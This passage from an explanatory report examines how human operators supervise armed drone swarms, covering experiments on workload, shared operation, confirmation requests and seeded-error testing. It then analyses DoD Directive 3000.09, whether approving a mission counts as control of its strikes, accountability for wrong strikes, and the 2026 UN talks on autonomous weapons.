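People preferred the highlights, and several said they drew attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. People rated their workload lowest when the software chose for them, but many found this frustrating. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide attention and not dictate it, which fits the aviators' results. The experiment's support for this comes mainly from people's comments, since highlighting didn't raise their scores either.

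### Two operators sharing one group

With a second operator, the army saves fewer staff than it hoped but can gain spare capacity, the time that the robots' routine needs don't fill. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo define it in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* as one minus the ratio of robots in use to fan-out, the number of robots an operator could handle. If an operator could handle seven drones but has four, spare capacity is 1 − 4/7, or 43 per cent.

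Whetten and colleagues had 16 people work alone and 32 in pairs, searching for bombs with six simulated robots or for bombs and mines with 14. On the task with 14 robots, members of pairs each answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. But the average pair found 30.5 mines in 20 minutes, barely more than the 28 that one person found. The researchers suggest that the pairs found the easy mines first and then had to hunt for scattered ones.

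In a simulation of what spare operator capacity might be worth, two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even after losing a fifth of their performance to coordination, because they could return to each robot before its performance fell too far. This result assumes that extra attention always helps, which isn't true of a swarm that needs time to settle. The benefit is simpler for confirmation requests, because a second operator makes it more likely that someone is free when four trucks appear at once.

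*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, compared two ways for a pair of operators to supervise 24 simulated robots searching for disaster victims. In half of the 24 pairs, each person took 12 robots. The other pairs shared all 24. The two groups didn't differ significantly in victims found or errors made. People who shared the robots reported a lower workload, and the busier member of each pair benefited most, apparently because their partner could help.

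Pairs also talked more when they shared, for about 178 seconds per 25-minute session compared with 53 seconds when they didn't. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors. Talking may have helped them correct each other, or better pairs may have talked more.

The experiment also tested a form of attention guidance. After 30 seconds on one robot, a beep prompted the operator to move on, and in one version the software switched to a random robot five seconds later. Among pairs who divided the robots, people took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim after it came into view when they had no guidance, and 88 seconds when they had only the beep. With the forced switch they took 129 seconds, so people again did worse when software moved them to a robot they hadn't chosen.

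When operators share drones, each may assume the other is watching. Gao and colleagues explored this only in a simulation, where one operator sometimes stopped responding and the other had to do more of the work. In the queueing example, two operators sharing 22 drones answer in 28 seconds on average, but if one stops answering, the other has 38 per cent more work than they can do and the queue keeps growing. If each had 11 drones of their own, the attentive operator would still answer theirs in 48 seconds on average.

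Neither of these experiments tested a compromise in which every request is assigned to a named person and passes to the other after, say, ten seconds without an answer.

### Fewer requests and a second look

The remaining measures deal directly with confirmation requests. The evidence for them comes more from calculations and related experiments than from people judging drone images.

A request limit stops the software from sending more requests than the operator can answer. Suppose each judgement takes exactly 15 seconds and each request expires after 30. If the software withholds new requests while the operator has one open and another waiting, the operator can answer every request they see in time. The table compares an operator under this rule with one who works through every request in order, including expired ones.

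| Drones | Answered in time without the limit | Answered in time with the limit | Never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 62% | 84% | 16% |
| 14 | 30% | 77% | 23% |
| 15 | 16% | 75% | 25% |

The gain is large because the operator no longer spends time on trucks that no decision can affect. The gain would be smaller if judgement times varied. The limit also works only if the drones do not strike when a request is withheld. Under management by exception, they would attack the targets the operator never saw.

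Bertuccelli and Cummings tested something similar in their drone photograph experiment, where the software took difficult photographs away after 25 seconds. Participants did not find more targets overall, so time limits may help more with stale requests than with hard ones.

Ranking requests by the time left or by the harm a mistake could do is a form of attention guidance. Results from the maze game suggest highlighting the most urgent request without opening it automatically. Grouping several photographs of the same truck into one request would also save time, but if the software merged two different trucks by mistake, the operator would approve both after looking at one.

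A second reviewer might catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each reviewer approves 95 per cent of correct detections and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and both must agree. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of wrong detections get through, but about 10 per cent of correct ones are rejected. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both people are looking at the same blurred thumbnail. If half the wrong images are misleading, and each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of approving any one of those and no chance of approving the rest, 8 per cent of all wrong detections get through. The reviewers also have to look at the same time, because two 15-second judgements in a row would use up the whole window.

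The Air Force researchers who proposed a separate confirmation step didn't test it. The closest evidence here comes from a study by Gao and colleagues. Sharing pairs deleted more of their own map marks than the others did (8.3 against 6.0), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

An army could instead have one person assign the drones' tasks and another judge the targets. Northrop's team divided its work in the OFFSET exercises but didn't compare the results with a single operator's. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, pairs could choose their own roles, and those in which one person concentrated on the mine-sweeping robots found more mines. The correlation was strong (0.89), but there were few pairs, and the stronger pairs may have been the ones who thought of specialising. A person who judges only targets wouldn't have to stop assessing a truck to free a blocked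 drone, but would know less about what the swarm was doing.

Requiring drones to hold fire unless the operator approves a strike makes it less dangerous for people on the ground when the operator falls behind, though it doesn't help the operator work faster. Tests with simulated approvals show that software can enforce this rule. The experiments with people changed the operator's workload along with the rule, so their results can't be attributed to the rule alone.

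### Voice and written orders

Speaking or typing an order in ordinary language could be quicker than choosing drones and waypoints on a map. In the busiest periods of Heard and colleagues' experiment, participants with voice control answered radio messages in 4.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for those without it. But the software only detected that they were speaking and assumed they had named the right radio and frequency, so the experiment doesn't include the delay and confusion of a misheard order.

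*UAV-SwarmAgent*, the 2026 system that turns written requests into search routes, was tested only in simulation, without operators. A test with people would have to measure how often the software misunderstood orders, how often the operator noticed, and how long corrections took. Spoken orders could also interfere with other work, since the OFFSET commanders were already talking with colleagues while they ran the swarm. A quicker way to give orders mainly helps operators assign tasks.

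### Testing supervision with known errors

A high approval rate can't show that any of these measures works. The rate depends on the share of detections that are correct (p), the share of correct detections the operator approves (h), and the share of wrong detections the operator approves (f).

Approval rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

An operator's approval rate does not show how carefully they check detections. Suppose 95 per cent of detections are correct, and a careful operator approves 98 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. That operator approves 94 per cent overall. Someone who approves 94 per cent at random, without looking, has the same rate but lets through about 94 per cent of the wrong ones. A low approval rate is not evidence of careful checking either, because it could come from a bad detector or an operator who rejects correct detections.

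A seeded-error test measures f directly. Testers mix detections they know to be wrong with ordinary ones, without telling the operator which are wrong or how many to expect. The testers might label a farmer's truck as military, attach an old photograph to a current position, or show the right truck with soldiers surrendering beside it. The drones must be simulated or unarmed, since some operators will approve the errors.

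For each inserted error, the testers need to record whether the operator approved it, rejected it in time, rejected it too late or never answered. Under management by consent, an operator who never answered would prevent every wrong strike, and so would one who rejected everything. The testers therefore also have to insert detections they know to be correct and count how many the operator approves in time.

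The test needs a baseline in which the same operators judge similar images from one drone with no deadline. If they approve the farmer's truck even then, the thumbnail or their training is the problem, and giving them fewer drones won't help. If they reject it with one drone but approve it with eleven, the workload is probably the cause.

Tests should vary the number of drones and the pace of requests separately, because the laboratory experiments often changed both together. For example, 11 drones could send one request a minute in one session and three in the next, and then four drones could do the same. Further sessions would interrupt the radio link, and testers would need to record both when the operator presses the button and when each answer reaches the drone. In the earlier example with 11 drones and a link that was down 40 per cent of the time, about 68 per cent of answers came too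 late, so under management by exception even an operator who recognised every error would stop only about a third of the wrong strikes.

Some errors should appear after approval. For example, a family could walk up to the truck while the drone is on its way. The testers would measure how often the operator notices and whether the abort arrives in time.

A short demonstration won't be enough, because an operator who misses one error in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of catching all of the first 20. If one request in 20 is a planted error, 20 errors take 400 requests, or nearly two and a half hours at the pace of the 11-drone example. Planting errors more often would save time, but operators would learn to expect mistakes and might check more carefully than they would with a detector that is almost always right.

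## Whether approving a mission counts as control of its strikes

Suppose an operator studies a scout drone's pictures of 20 armoured vehicles on a road and approves an attack on the column. Twelve drones set off, and jamming cuts their link to the operator. Twenty minutes later, each drone searches with its own camera, chooses a vehicle and dives. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the operator, who made one decision, controlled the twelve strikes or only the launch. Tests can show how often such an attack goes wrong, but not how much a person must decide before the strikes count as their choice.

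### The American rules

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) says that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person in the loop. Horowitz was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive when its last revision began. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version. Officials still often describe American policy as keeping a person in the loop, and a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes this rule to the directive.

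The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how an army uses the weapon.

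The directive's definitions are more specific. The table applies them to the twelve drones.

| Class of weapon | Who selects the targets | When the twelve drones would belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who selects individual targets or a "specific target group" | If the column is such a group and the drones attack only its vehicles |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, though its design lets an operator override it | If the drones may choose vehicles outside the group, and an operator can override them |
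| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | If they may choose such vehicles and have no override |

Just Security reports that one of the Pentagon's examples of a specific target group is "a particular formation of enemy tanks". The twelve drones could therefore count as semi-autonomous, even though each chooses its own vehicle and nobody can stop it. The middle category has a similar gap, because the definition DefenseScoop quotes covers weapons "designed to allow operators to override" them. On that wording, a drone could stay in the category even while jamming blocks the override.

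A weapon classed as autonomous normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, while one classed as semi-autonomous doesn't. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt only when used against equipment in certain defensive roles, such as protecting a base from a mass missile attack, so drones sent to attack a column would not be exempt.

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft lost contact with its operator, it could not select targets that no authorised person had already selected. The policy section of the 2023 text omits this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, since a weapon that selects new targets no longer counts as semi-autonomous. The 2023 text also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander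 intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator, and a drone that has lost its link can only stop.

That limit works well if the column has left the area, but less well if the tanks have scattered within it. Just Security describes a very similar case. A swarm arrives 20 minutes after a scout found a tank formation, and by then the tanks have separated to seek cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

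A revised directive could settle this. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. No update appears to have come out by late November, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public text. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". During the jamming, nobody could monitor the twelve drones or correct what they did.

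Other American documents differ on the human role. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

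### Control through the earlier decision

Militaries have long used weapons that they can't recall or redirect once fired, such as artillery shells and early Tomahawk missiles. People still hold the gunner or the commander responsible, because that person chose the target and knew roughly what the weapon would do. By the same reasoning, the operator controls the twelve strikes if they understand how the drones choose vehicles, know that the column is military and know what else is on the road.

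Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. Just Security gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone that, from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy radar transmitters. Its user decided where to send it and what kind of signal it would attack, but not which transmitter it would hit.

The operator may also be better informed before launch than during the attack. Before launch, the operator can compare several pictures, read intelligence reports and ask a lawyer. If all twelve drones sent confirmation requests together on arrival, the operator would answer only two in time, as in the convoy example. Requiring twelve separate approvals could therefore mean that ten targets are missed, or that the operator approves all twelve after barely looking at them.

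The comparison with artillery has limits. Shells scatter around the point the gunner aimed at, and test firing shows how widely. A drone's mistakes depend on what its camera picks up when it arrives, so it could hit a tractor a kilometre from the intended tank because the two look alike. Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, is a closer comparison, but probably fewer things match a radar signal than match the shape of a vehicle under trees.

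### The case for judging each attack

Critics object that the operator approved a kind of target, while the law also protects people near it. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Knowing that the column consists of tanks helps with the first duty, but whether a strike on the ninth tank would cause disproportionate harm depends on where that tank is when the drone dives. It may have stopped beside a clinic, for example.

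The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict or limit, which makes these rules harder to obey. Once the link fails, the operator in this case lacks the awareness, time and means to intervene that the committee expects a supervisor to have. Sharkey's ideal form of control would rule out relying on a picture 20 minutes old.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. (The United States has not ratified this protocol.) An operator who sees nothing cannot tell when this duty applies. Those who count the earlier approval as control can answer that a gunner also sees nothing once the shell is in the air.

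Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole operation against the column is one attack, a person assessed it before launch, but if each of the twelve dives is a separate attack, nobody assessed any of them in its surroundings.

Sending drones against a tank column differs from sending twelve soldiers, though defenders of mission approval might add that a commander doesn't approve every shot the soldiers fire either. Each soldier can notice a crew climbing out with their hands up, and has a legal duty to hold fire. A drone whose software only recognises tanks would correctly detect the tank and attack anyway.

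The Red Cross's proposal might allow the attack on the column under strict conditions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the organisation wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The twelve drones target vehicles, although the vehicles have crews. Whether the drones are unpredictable depends on how well their software works in that place.

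### How far the facts can decide it

Both arguments rest on assumptions about what happens after approval. If the armoured vehicles can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, after a two-minute flight they are within one kilometre of where the scout saw them, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After a 20-minute flight, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres, which is a hundred times as large. An operator who checked the road for civilians has checked very little of that area.

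A commander can limit this by forbidding the drones to search more than a kilometre from the last sighting. Some tanks would then escape, but the operator would know about more of what the drones could hit. The limit wouldn't help if a bus full of refugees drove into the area after the scout left.

The detector's reliability also depends on where the drones search. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for armour. On a closed road with only the column on it, there are no civilian vehicles to mistake. If the column scatters and the drones search a district with four of its tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, the software will identify an average of 3.8 tanks and three civilian vehicles as armour. Twelve drones are enough to attack all of them. The operator could have known both error rates before launch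 and still not have expected this result.

An approval also shows control only if the operator could have refused. A person who has ten seconds to accept a plan, lacks the scout's pictures or expects punishment for delay may approve anything. An army could adapt the seeded-error test to mission plans by planting errors such as a search area that includes a village. If operators approve nearly all the faulty plans, their approval of a mission doesn't establish control of its strikes, even when the weapons work exactly as promised.

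### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the ninth drone hits the bus. Investigators may blame the operator, who is on record as approving the mission but could neither see the bus nor call the drone back. Hawley saw similar unfairness in the reprimand an Army board recommended after the Patriot accident with the F/A-18. Campaigners fear the opposite result, that nobody will answer for the deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations.

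The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command", without dividing it between them. There is a good case for placing much of it above the operator, with the people who decided to send drones on a 20-minute flight into jamming, accepted the detector, let the drones continue without a link and assigned one person to supervise them. They had weeks to make these decisions and could have chosen differently.

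Directive 3000.09 partly supports this view. It requires appropriate care from those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it, and makes the armed services responsible for training, tactics and testing. It also requires controls that clearly show what the operator must do and what the system will do. If the operator didn't know that the drones would keep searching after the column scattered, the fault may lie with whoever designed the display or the training. That mistake wouldn't excuse an operator who approved the column as a target without noticing a bus in the scout's pictures.

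Establishing legal liability is harder. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would probably have to show that the commander's own decision to attack was unlawful. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security describes it as unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible.

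Blaming those who set the rules also requires evidence of how the weapon performed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The projects had uses besides target identification, and some were at an early stage, so the review doesn't measure how armies supervise swarms. Without monitoring, though, investigators might more easily find a record of the operator's approval than of the warnings that senior officers ignored.

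### What the UN talks had settled by November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, and have argued over how to describe human control. The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight", NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states supported in September 2025. None of these phrases by itself settles whether approving the column is enough.

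During the March 2026 session of the treaty's expert group, the number of states willing to negotiate from the draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that 128 states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which had been one of the main disputes. The group also agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

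The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

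The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement remained possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

By late November 2026, the talks had produced no binding rule that a person must approve each strike, watch it or be able to stop it. Existing humanitarian law still applies to the twelve drones, as it does to any weapon. The conference's president said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. The drones could be prohibited or regulated, depending partly on whether states count approving an attack on the column as human control over the choice of each vehicle.
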